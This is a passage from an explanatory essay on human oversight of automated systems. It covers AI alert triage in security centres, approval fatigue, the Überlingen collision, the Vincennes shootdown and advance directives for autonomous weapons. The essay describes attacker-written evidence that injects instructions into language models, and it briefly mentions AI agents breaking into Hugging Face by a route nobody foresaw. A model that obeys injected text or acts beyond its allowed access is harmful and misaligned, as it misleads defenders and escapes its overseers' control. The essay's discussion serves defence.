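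There is little evidence from working security centres. Of the 87 main studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only nine used data from a working centre, and only one tested its method in more than one environment. Microsoft's GUIDE, the largest public dataset in the survey, contains 1.6 million alerts and records how analysts classified incidents, but not how they investigated them. Some results from single organisations are strong. One filter recognised 99.6% of the most critical alerts, though members of the survey team built it. In a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant, 149 novice analysts worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the trial was not blinded. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

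People without security training are in a worse position, because they can't recognise a bad answer. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) considers police officers who arrive first at a computer crime. Sleeba C and Nath asked the language model DeepSeek, in five slightly different ways, whether to switch off a computer that might have ransomware, which locks files to extort money. Three replies favoured switching it off and two advised against it. Sleeba C and Nath say the correct answer is no, because switching it off may destroy encryption keys held in memory.

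Five selected replies illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is. Sleeba C and Nath list rephrasing a question several times and taking the majority answer as one remedy, but in their own example the majority was wrong. They also point out that some official guides recommend shutting the machine down immediately, while others recommend isolating it first. An officer at the scene can't settle which to do, so her force should choose one instruction beforehand and put it in her playbook. The AI tests that Sleeba C and Nath reviewed would not reveal the danger, because an accuracy score counts a command that destroys the evidence the same as any other wrong answer.

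### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person sometimes says no. If an analyst gets 60 automated approval requests in an eight-hour shift, and each takes five to ten minutes to check, she has five to ten hours of checking to do. She will probably start approving requests after a glance, particularly if the last 50 were correct.

This is hard to detect from the outside. Freitas and colleagues found that analysts kept the software's ordering of incidents in 97.4% of about 354,000 sessions. The ordering may have been good, or people may rarely change a default. A 97% approval rate would be ambiguous for the same reason.

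The most promising remedy is to ask for approval less often. If software can end sessions and hold suspicious payments by itself, the analyst has time to think about the database. The software can also combine related alerts into one request. People should still review a sample of the automatic actions afterwards, because a faulty rule could otherwise keep logging out the same innocent employees for months.

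An organisation can also check whether its approvers are paying attention. Separate records of approvals and results, like those in the design by Huynh and colleagues, would show how long each decision took, how often people refused and how many approved actions turned out to be mistakes. A manager could occasionally insert a false request that a careful reader would reject. The system by Huynh and colleagues has a dry-run mode, which goes through a response without carrying it out, so mistakenly approving a test need not block anyone. Test requests also take up approvers' attention, so there should be few of them.

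Requiring a second approver is less reliable than it looks, because each approver may assume that the other has read the evidence. Giving them different jobs would be better. For the database, a security analyst could confirm that the attack is real, and the manager responsible for the service could confirm what isolation would break.

### Evidence written by the attacker

An investigator has to read e-mails, file names and web requests that the attacker may have written. Human investigators know that this material may be deceptive, but a language model can mistake text in it for an instruction. An attacker could use this to get an alert dismissed or to make the defenders block something they need.

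Barnes included hostile text in the simulated attacks. Crude attempts to override the models' instructions rarely worked, but text that resembled ordinary security material succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. The true risk could be higher because a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until it works. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers have seldom tested alert-screening tools against attackers who adapt.

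It is sensible to assume that hostile text will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can do. In the university design, hostile text can't lower the severity of an alert or block an address, because the model can't do either. It can still affect what the administrator reads. The checking program can correct a severity rating that doesn't match the rules, but it is less likely to catch a plausible false sentence, such as a claim that the password guessing was a scheduled test.

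An administrator who decides requests from the model's summary alone therefore gives the attacker some influence over the decision. The approval screen should show her the key original records beside the summary and mark any text that an outsider could have written. For serious actions, the organisation can also require evidence from a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the bank's own list of transfers rather than an e-mail reporting a theft.

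Fixed rules do not remove the problem, because an attacker who learns the thresholds can stay just below them. An attacker who controls one computer in a shared room can also trip a threshold on purpose to make the university block its own students. The whitelist and the time limit on blocks would reduce that damage.

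## Überlingen 2002: when a machine and a human give opposite orders

Security teams usually require a person's approval before their software does anything drastic, but in one situation airline pilots must follow a machine over a person. If a cockpit device called TCAS tells them to climb to avoid another aircraft while an air traffic controller is telling them to descend, they must climb. The rule became clear only after two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

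### How TCAS separates two aircraft

TCAS, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. Every second, it recalculates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest together. If they are flying steadily towards the same point, this is roughly

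time left = distance ÷ closing speed.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes what happens next. At cruising altitude, a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain, and the pilots look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre yet. If the two aircraft are still going to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, the pilots hear an instruction to climb or descend. At Überlingen the instruction came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots (nautical miles per hour), which left 7.11 ÷ 710 of an hour, or 36 seconds, and they did collide 36 seconds later.

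The devices in the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots, who still fly the aircraft themselves, have five seconds to start the manoeuvre and should reach a rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can tell them to climb or descend faster or, under strict conditions, reverse both instructions. In 2002 TCAS did not send its instructions to the controller, who found out about them only if a pilot reported them by radio.

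### One controller and two workstations

A Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Italy to Brussels. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both because Germany had delegated that part of its airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide.

Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. This was normal when traffic was light, and Skyguide's managers had tolerated it for years although it had no official basis. The controller who stayed did the planning, the radar control and part of the supervisor's job.

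Technicians were also reorganising the control room's systems, which disabled a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing on his screen showed that the warning was off, so its absence seemed normal. The work also cut the direct telephone lines, and the backup line had a fault. He tried seven times to ring Friedrichshafen airport about a late Airbus, which he was guiding from a second workstation on another frequency. A system manager in the room could have suggested an alternative, but nobody had told the controller that the manager was there to help.

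Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were responsible for neighbouring airspace, saw the danger. Their own alarm sounded just over two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The rules did not allow them to instruct aircraft in Zurich's area without Zurich's agreement, and the controller in Zurich, who had the authority to act, didn't know about the danger. Even a working telephone might not have been enough. By the BFU's calculation, the Tupolev needed an order to descend by 21:33:49 (UTC) to keep the prescribed distance, only 13 seconds after Karlsruhe's first attempt to call.

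The Zurich controller noticed the conflict a minute after that deadline.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller began ordering the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot began to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
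| 29 | The controller repeated his order |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller did not hear the 757's report because he thought he had solved the problem and had gone back to the Airbus.

The controller's order came late, but it could have worked. By the time of the collision, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, and it would probably have passed safely beneath the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS instructions accurately. They collided because the 757's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

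The sequence of the instructions probably mattered. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent. The copilot who questioned the descent had no assigned role on that flight, and he brought up the climb instruction again eight seconds before the collision. The controller's second order seemed to confirm the crew's choice to descend, although he also told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

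### Rules that pointed both ways

The Tupolev's crew could have found support for either choice in the documents that applied to them. Their airline's manual described following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide likewise called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted.

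The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had not resolved this. Its flight procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. Its warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to TCAS was in a separate annex made up mostly of technical specifications. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the ambiguity led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently.

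ICAO had a sensible rule that once a crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller had to stop trying to change the aircraft's path. He became responsible again for keeping it clear of other aircraft only after the crew reported that they were back to following his clearance and he acknowledged the report. But the 757's crew did not manage to report their manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, partly because the controller was using the frequency to repeat his order to the Tupolev.

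Someone with an hour to read the rules carefully might have concluded that the Tupolev's crew were forbidden to descend, and the BFU counts their descent as an immediate cause of the accident. But the crew had only seconds, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. According to their airline, the pilots had never faced a TCAS event in flight either. The 757's pilots had trained for such events in a simulator, and the pilot at the controls began his descent within about two seconds.

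### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, the same contradiction had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747. TCAS instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The trainee's supervisor tried to correct the mistake but used a flight number that did not exist.

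The 747's crew saw the other aircraft in time to dodge it, and the two passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre threw people and drinks carts against the ceiling and injured 100. This happened in daylight, whereas at Überlingen it was dark and neither crew could judge the other's path by eye until it was too late.

In July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, Japanese investigators published a report asking ICAO to make clear that TCAS always takes priority over a controller. German investigators made a similar recommendation that October. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, nearly three years after the near-collision the Japanese had investigated. When a near miss reveals contradictory instructions, an organisation could at least decide provisionally which one prevails while it investigates the rest.

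### Why the machine has priority

ICAO's rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the slogan that a human must always decide. The people who wrote it considered a conflict between a person and a machine and chose the machine. They made that commitment in advance, with time to study how the machine behaved. The rule is also narrow, because crews return to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed, and controllers still direct the aircraft for the rest of the flight.

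TCAS had better information than the controller at Überlingen. It recalculated every second, while his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The 757's descent appeared on his screen only eight seconds before the collision.

Accuracy is only part of the case for the rule, because each crew's safety also depends on what the other crew does. If every crew followed TCAS nine times in ten, and crews chose independently, both would follow it in 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9). Most of the other encounters would not end in a collision, but no crew could rely on the other aircraft moving the right way. A pilot who overrules TCAS, even on a good hunch, makes the other crew's instruction less safe. The BFU therefore concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it.

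TCAS also had a weakness. When the Tupolev kept descending, this version could reverse its instructions only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, but the aircraft were descending almost level with each other. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, and that this would have separated the aircraft if the 757's crew had followed it. Those who give a machine priority therefore have a duty to keep looking for its faults and to install the corrections.

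### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Several conditions made it reasonable to give TCAS priority. A language model that investigates a cyberattack and chooses how to contain it meets few of them.

| Condition | TCAS | A language model containing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible actions | Climb, descend or change the rate | Many, some with effects on other systems |
| No time to consult anyone | 35 seconds | Sometimes |
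| Better information than the person | Newer than the controller's | Often more, but an attacker may have written some of it |
| Repeatable behaviour | Simulations reproduced its instructions | The same evidence can lead to different answers |
| Coordinated actions | The two devices choose opposite directions | Separate tools may know nothing of each other |
| Cheap false alarms | A brief change of altitude | Anything from one lost session to a stopped business |

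Testing is the hardest condition to meet. Eurocontrol could replay the encounter through the same logic and establish that TCAS had worked as designed. The language models that Barnes tested took wrong containment actions far too often to justify requiring anyone to obey them. Later models may do better, but the organisation would need to test them on its own systems before giving them priority, and again after every change of model.

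Simpler software can meet the conditions. A program that disconnects a trading system when the orders it sends stop matching its customers' orders has one action and a clear trigger, and engineers can replay old trading days to see when it would have disconnected the system. A firm could reasonably forbid staff to override it for the first few minutes. A language model might help to write the rule or explain afterwards why it was triggered.

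In a computer emergency, a company can often pause the system. The crews at Überlingen couldn't stop in mid-air, and doing nothing would have put both in danger. A company could therefore let either the person or the machine stop the system, and require a review before either restarts it over the other's objection. This settles many conflicts without having to decide which of the two is generally more reliable, but it doesn't work where stopping is itself dangerous.

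Coordination can fail on the ground too. Suppose a company runs its service on two servers and suspects an intruder is in one of them. An AI tool isolates the first server and relies on the second to keep the service running. An engineer who doesn't know this shuts down the second, intending to keep the first. Either action alone would have been sensible, but together they take the service offline. To avoid this, the company could let only one of them, the tool or the engineer, act on those servers at a time. It could also have the tool announce each action automatically, whereas the 757's crew had to announce theirs by voice at the busiest moment of the flight.

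### Who took the blame

The BFU's legal task was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Besides the late order and the Tupolev's descent, it named two deeper causes: the rules on TCAS were contradictory, and management had tolerated one controller working alone at night. According to FlightGlobal, Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

In February 2004, before the report came out, a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev went to the controller's home and killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide over the collision. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth and acquitted four other employees.

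Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor over the 2001 near-collision. A district court acquitted them in 2006, but an appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2010. The two countries punished people at different levels for accidents that happened in much the same way, although the facts and the law also differed.

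In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest the controls of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame and the system's reputation survives, even if the person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

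Her idea fits the Zurich controller well, but he also made mistakes. He turned his attention back to the Airbus too early, and he did not think to ask the assistant beside him to make the telephone calls. The BFU found that he could generally have handled three aircraft safely, but also that he was in no position to carry out safely all the tasks he had taken on. Both findings may be true, since three aircraft are manageable when the telephones work.

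### Can there be nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it behaves and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Matthias argues that holding either responsible for what it did would then be unjust, and that society must accept this gap or stop using such machines.

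TCAS does not create this kind of gap, because its designers fixed its logic and investigators could check it. Language models come closer to what Matthias described. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to break into Hugging Face, and probably nobody could have predicted the route the agents took.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but should know that it might bite one. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that a responsibility gap is not an inevitable result of the technology, but depends on how people choose to assign responsibility. On this view, whoever decides what an AI system may touch, who watches it and how anyone can stop it is accountable for those decisions.

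The reply is convincing when people could have foreseen the danger in outline, as OpenAI's staff could once they had seen agents reach the internet. It is less convincing when a careful organisation has tested a system and limited its access, but still meets a kind of failure nobody had imagined. The organisation can owe the victims compensation, but it would be odd to call its managers negligent.

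### Answering for a choice and for its conditions

Much of the argument about blame becomes easier if one separates responsibility for a decision from responsibility for the conditions under which somebody made it. The controller could answer for going back to the Airbus too soon. Skyguide's managers had to answer for leaving him alone at night and for failing to assess the risk of that or of the technicians' work, and ICAO for leaving pilots without a clear order of priority. The managers' failures don't excuse the controller's mistakes, or vice versa.

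Investigators can judge whether to focus on the conditions or the decision by imagining another competent person in the same position. The conditions deserve most of the attention if most people with the same training and information would have done the same thing, and the decision does if most would have done better. Investigators have to set aside what they learned afterwards, which is difficult when they already know that two aircraft collided.

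A priority rule also limits what the person on duty can be blamed for. Suppose a rule requires the engineer at 3 a.m. to obey an automatic shutdown for the first ten minutes. If the shutdown turns out to be a false alarm, the directors who adopted the rule answer for the lost business, and she answers only for following the rule and noticing any exception written into it. If the rule just told her to "exercise judgement", she could be blamed whether she stopped the system or left it on. An organisation that gives her the decision should therefore also give her the time, information and authority to make it.

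Skyguide's night arrangement involved no learning machine, but because it was unofficial, it was harder to identify the person who had accepted the risk. An organisation can avoid this confusion by having a named person approve in writing any arrangement that leaves one human in charge of several automated systems, including arrangements that developed by habit.

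## Military force: approval in the moment or limits set beforehand

Airline pilots must follow their collision-avoidance device even when a controller contradicts it. In armed forces, by contrast, a machine usually finds and tracks a possible target, and a person decides whether to fire. The American cruiser USS Vincennes used this arrangement on 3 July 1988, when its captain shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

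### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The US Navy's inquiry report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed.

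The Vincennes had Aegis, a radar and missile system that could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. About three minutes into the airliner's flight, an operator saw a military identification code on his display and announced an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away, so he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

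The captain, William Rogers, told his superior that he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. His superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. It did not answer the warnings, but at 20 miles Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. Crew members then told him that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although it was still climbing.

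| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's records | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Fogarty offers two explanations for the false reports. The petty officer who made most of them was convinced he was watching an F-14, and may have unconsciously made the evidence fit. Or he may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his colleagues may have mistaken the numbers for altitudes.

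Rogers could not have caught the mistake on the large screen he was using, because it did not show altitude. The officer who advised him on air threats had the correct altitude on his own console but passed on the report without checking. The inquiry estimated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the speedboats, which he considered more dangerous.

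The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an attacker could also have struck from 13,000 feet. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data.

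So reserving the decision for a human did not ensure a good one. But the machine may have contributed to the mistake. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, reports that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The crew answered "descending", which described the jet rather than the airliner. Cox's version is plausible. Although the 1988 inquiry had ruled out a mix-up of tracks between ships, its timeline shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

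A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner, and its captain correctly judged it to be civilian. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes's crew because he assumed that their better radar gave them a better picture. A standing duty to report any disagreement about a target would have led him to speak up despite that assumption, and the report would have taken a few seconds.

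Early studies of the shooting focused on stress. Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, focused instead on organisational and contextual factors, and some of the inquiry's findings support this approach. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer responsible for checking the operators' reports.

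The false report of a descent also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving.

### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

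Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and in doing so he kept his leaders from having to decide within minutes based on a false finding.

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both compared what the machine showed with what they expected an attack to look like. This helped Petrov recognize a false alarm, but it led the crew, whom intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, to miss a correct reading. Two cases can't establish whether people or machines are more reliable. But Petrov had a second, independent source, whereas the reports that reached Rogers may all have started with one man. Petrov could also wait a few minutes for the radar, while Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he waited.

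### The argument for judging earlier

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, that human oversight becomes less reliable as decisions become more urgent. He therefore thinks people should exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they design a system and set its limits. Operators would still watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, but their power to overrule individual decisions would no longer be the main safeguard.

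In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless, so soldiers have to look for clues in how, when and where a van moves. Any way of choosing targets will let some attackers through or kill some innocent people, and usually it will do both.

Santoro is most convincing about who should decide how to weigh those errors. Suppose that failing to stop an attacking aircraft would kill 50 sailors, and that shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 290 passengers. If every life counts equally, firing is justified only when the aircraft is more than about 85% likely to be hostile (290 ÷ 340). If the navy counts each of its own sailors twice, the threshold falls to about 74%. As with the engineer at 3 a.m., someone senior should decide that weighting beforehand. But the captain still needs to know how likely it is that this particular aircraft is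 hostile.

The rest of Santoro's argument is weaker because it assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. Petrov had more, because he knew how new the satellites were. The Vincennes had an airline timetable in its control room, but according to Cox a sailor who checked it found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the times were in another time zone and the plane had left 27 minutes late. Designers could have fed the timetable into the software, as Santoro would presumably recommend, but until they do, the operator may have information that the system lacks.

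He also argues that if contextual clues are systematic enough to guide soldiers, designers can build them into a model. The Vincennes case partly supports this. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside an airline corridor and sending a civilian code, and a simple program could have warned the crew that this did not look like an attack. But an enemy who learns what the program classifies as harmless can imitate it. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

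One objection is that combat is too varied for any model. Santoro replies that a frightened, overloaded person would do no better in a situation that was new to the model. That may be true, but sometimes neither the person nor the model has to decide immediately. A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation could hold fire by default and pass the case to somebody with more time. This would often work for a van, but not for a missile ten seconds away.

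Human approval can still be worth having, even though research on stress suggests that people judge worse under threat. Suppose a system wrongly selects ten civilian vans, and the person who approves its strikes blocks only three of those strikes. She saves the people in those three vans, though she will probably also block some justified strikes. However, the designers may test the system less carefully because they know she is there.

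The Vincennes is also a difficult case for prior limits. Rogers had announced a limit of 20 miles. Software enforcing that limit would have fired the missiles about a minute and a half earlier. Because Rogers had discretion, the crew had that much more time to discover their mistake, although they didn't. Fogarty also found that Rogers had complied with the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when American forces could fire, given what he had been told. The Navy had revised those rules after an earlier attack to make clear that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Written limits can therefore fail when people apply them to false information, and they can also encourage people to fire.

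Watching the system for signs of trouble has limits too. If a fault raises the share of mistaken strikes from 5% to 10%, an operator should expect two mistakes in 20 strikes instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. It may also take days to learn whom a strike killed.

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, applies the argument to civilian work. If dispatch software sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, overruling individual dispatches doesn't fix the cause, so the designers should correct the data and the measure of risk. The case for relying on design is arguably stronger here than in war, because a city can compare thousands of dispatches with what officers found, while an army may have few real engagements to learn from and its enemy keeps changing tactics.

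### Responsibility without time to decide

Nobody was held answerable in the Vincennes case, although accountability is a common reason for keeping a person at the moment of decision. Fogarty recommended that nobody be disciplined. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the altitude, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

A person's approval can also be purely formal. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator has five thousandths of a second per target. Simpson argues that she is not really responsible for the individual shots, and that an armed force would be exploiting her if it used her to avoid blame. Responsibility belongs mainly to the people who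 authorised the system and set the rules for its use.

Simpson extends this to commanders who have more time but can't judge the advice they get. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Experts watching thought it was a mistake, but later commentators suggested that it won the game. If an AI adviser proposes something equally strange, a commander has little except the system's general record to help her judge whether it is brilliant or wrong. He concludes that if she uses the system as instructed, she should not be blamed for a bad result.

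This probably excuses her too much. She may not understand why the system recommends sending tanks into a narrow street, but she can see that soldiers and residents are likely to die there, and she can ask for more evidence before she gives the order. If the blame always went to the people who had approved the software, she would have less reason to ask. Simpson himself points out that a system doesn't face the real enemy in training exercises, so a good record in training may mislead her.

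Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. He says an institution that authorises them must ensure that the risk to civilians is lower than it would be from a force without them, and as low as the technology allows.

### The advance control directive

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an advance control directive, a document that would tie this earlier judgement to a named commander. It would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can direct it, because it is out of contact or events are moving too fast. The directive resembles the advance care directives that patients have been able to write since the 1970s, which record what treatment they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt argues that a weapon whose use is justified should have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

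The commander would prepare the limits with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations. The simulations would slow down a fast event, such as a cyberattack, so that people could consider each choice, and speed up a slow one, such as a months-long undersea patrol, so that they could stay alert. Just as a patient's consent may be invalid if her doctors misled her, a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not take full responsibility for what she signed.

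Suppose a navy anchors an uncrewed barge with an automatic gun beside a fuel depot to protect it from attack drones. Operators ashore normally approve each shot by radio, but the enemy may jam the signal. A drone flying at 120 km/h crosses the gun's 1.5 km range in 45 seconds. That is enough time to approve one shot, but if 20 drones arrive together, an operator has little more than two seconds for each. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive, which the commander might fill in as follows.

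| Content | What the commander might write |
|---|---|
| Capability | The gun has radar and a camera, which cannot tell an armed drone from an unarmed one |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and no boats in the line of fire |
| Authorised mission | If the radio link fails, fire at drones approaching the depot, but never at people, boats or crewed aircraft |
| Legal framework | The rules of engagement and the legal review of the gun |
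| Goals and risk preferences | Accept damage to the depot rather than fire at an unidentified aircraft |
| Responsibility | The manufacturer answers for the recognition software, the commander for permitting its use |
| Safety | Stop firing if the radar and camera disagree |
| Damaged equipment | The harbour team disables and recovers the gun |
| Records | Store every target, shot and decision to hold fire, and send them ashore when the link returns |

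Devitt's directive applies for a specified period, but her list has no entry for expiry or early cancellation. The commander should add one. This directive could lapse after six hours, when the link returns, or when any operating condition no longer holds, and a new commander would have to sign it again.

At 2 p.m. the enemy jams the link and sends 12 drones. The gun shoots them down but also destroys a television crew's drone. At 2:40 a rescue helicopter flies over, and the gun does not fire. At 3 p.m. fog cuts visibility to 2 km, the gun's authorization to fire lapses, and the next drone damages the depot.

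The commander answers for the television crew's drone, because she knew the camera could not tell it from an armed one and accepted the risk. She also answers for the damage to the depot, because she chose the visibility limit, though she may well have chosen correctly. If the gun had fired at the helicopter, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had foreseen the error. The manufacturer would be responsible if it had hidden a fault, the testers if they had found one and not told her, and the commander if they had told her and she had signed anyway. Devitt expects senior commanders to understand the directives below them and accept ultimate responsibility for each deployment, so her superiors would also be responsible.

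### What a signature cannot settle

Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is poor, since much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations cover what later happens. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change its mind. This reply is convincing for a gun on a barge but weak for a machine that helps soldiers search a town.

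Prior limits also conflict with a legal duty. Under the laws of war, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Devitt accepts that commanders must make this assessment themselves, in the circumstances in which they use force. Bombing a truck outside a school might be lawful at midnight but unlawful at noon, when children may be there. A commander who signs a directive in advance can't weigh harm to children she doesn't know about. She can only narrow the permitted circumstances until a single judgement reasonably covers them all, as the barge's commander tried to do.

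The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt cites, would not be satisfied with that. It wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. It also wants a ban on those that target people. The barge does not target people, but nobody could switch it off while the enemy was jamming the link.

Critics also have reason to fear that a directive would become a licence. Unlike a patient, who accepts risks to her own body, a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of documents so that later directives take less work. That would also make it easy for a commander to sign last month's directive again without checking whether fishing boats have returned to the harbour.

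In a situation nobody foresaw, a prohibition set in advance is less dangerous than a permission. If a commander forbids an autonomous gun guarding a depot to fire at crewed aircraft, she may lose the depot. If she instead permits it to fire at anything fast and low, it may kill a helicopter crew. An armed force can therefore set firm prohibitions in advance and still require a person's approval whenever there is time. It needs to give permission in advance only for cases where approval can't be obtained in time, such as 20 drones arriving while the radio is jammed.

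Some limits work only if the people they affect know about them. After the shooting, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume aircraft over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had been assigned 14,000 feet, so the rule would have protected its passengers only if the airline had known about it and changed the route.

### Nuclear weapons and the American directive

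The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, sets the rules for autonomous weapons but leaves open when people must exercise their judgement. According to the Modern War Institute article, it neither prohibits these weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean a commander approving each strike or signing something like Devitt's directive. The article, published while the department was spreading AI tools, still treats this as the governing rule in 2026.

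Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese presidents, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. They did not define "human control" or set out any way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, and a political statement of this kind does not legally bind his successors.

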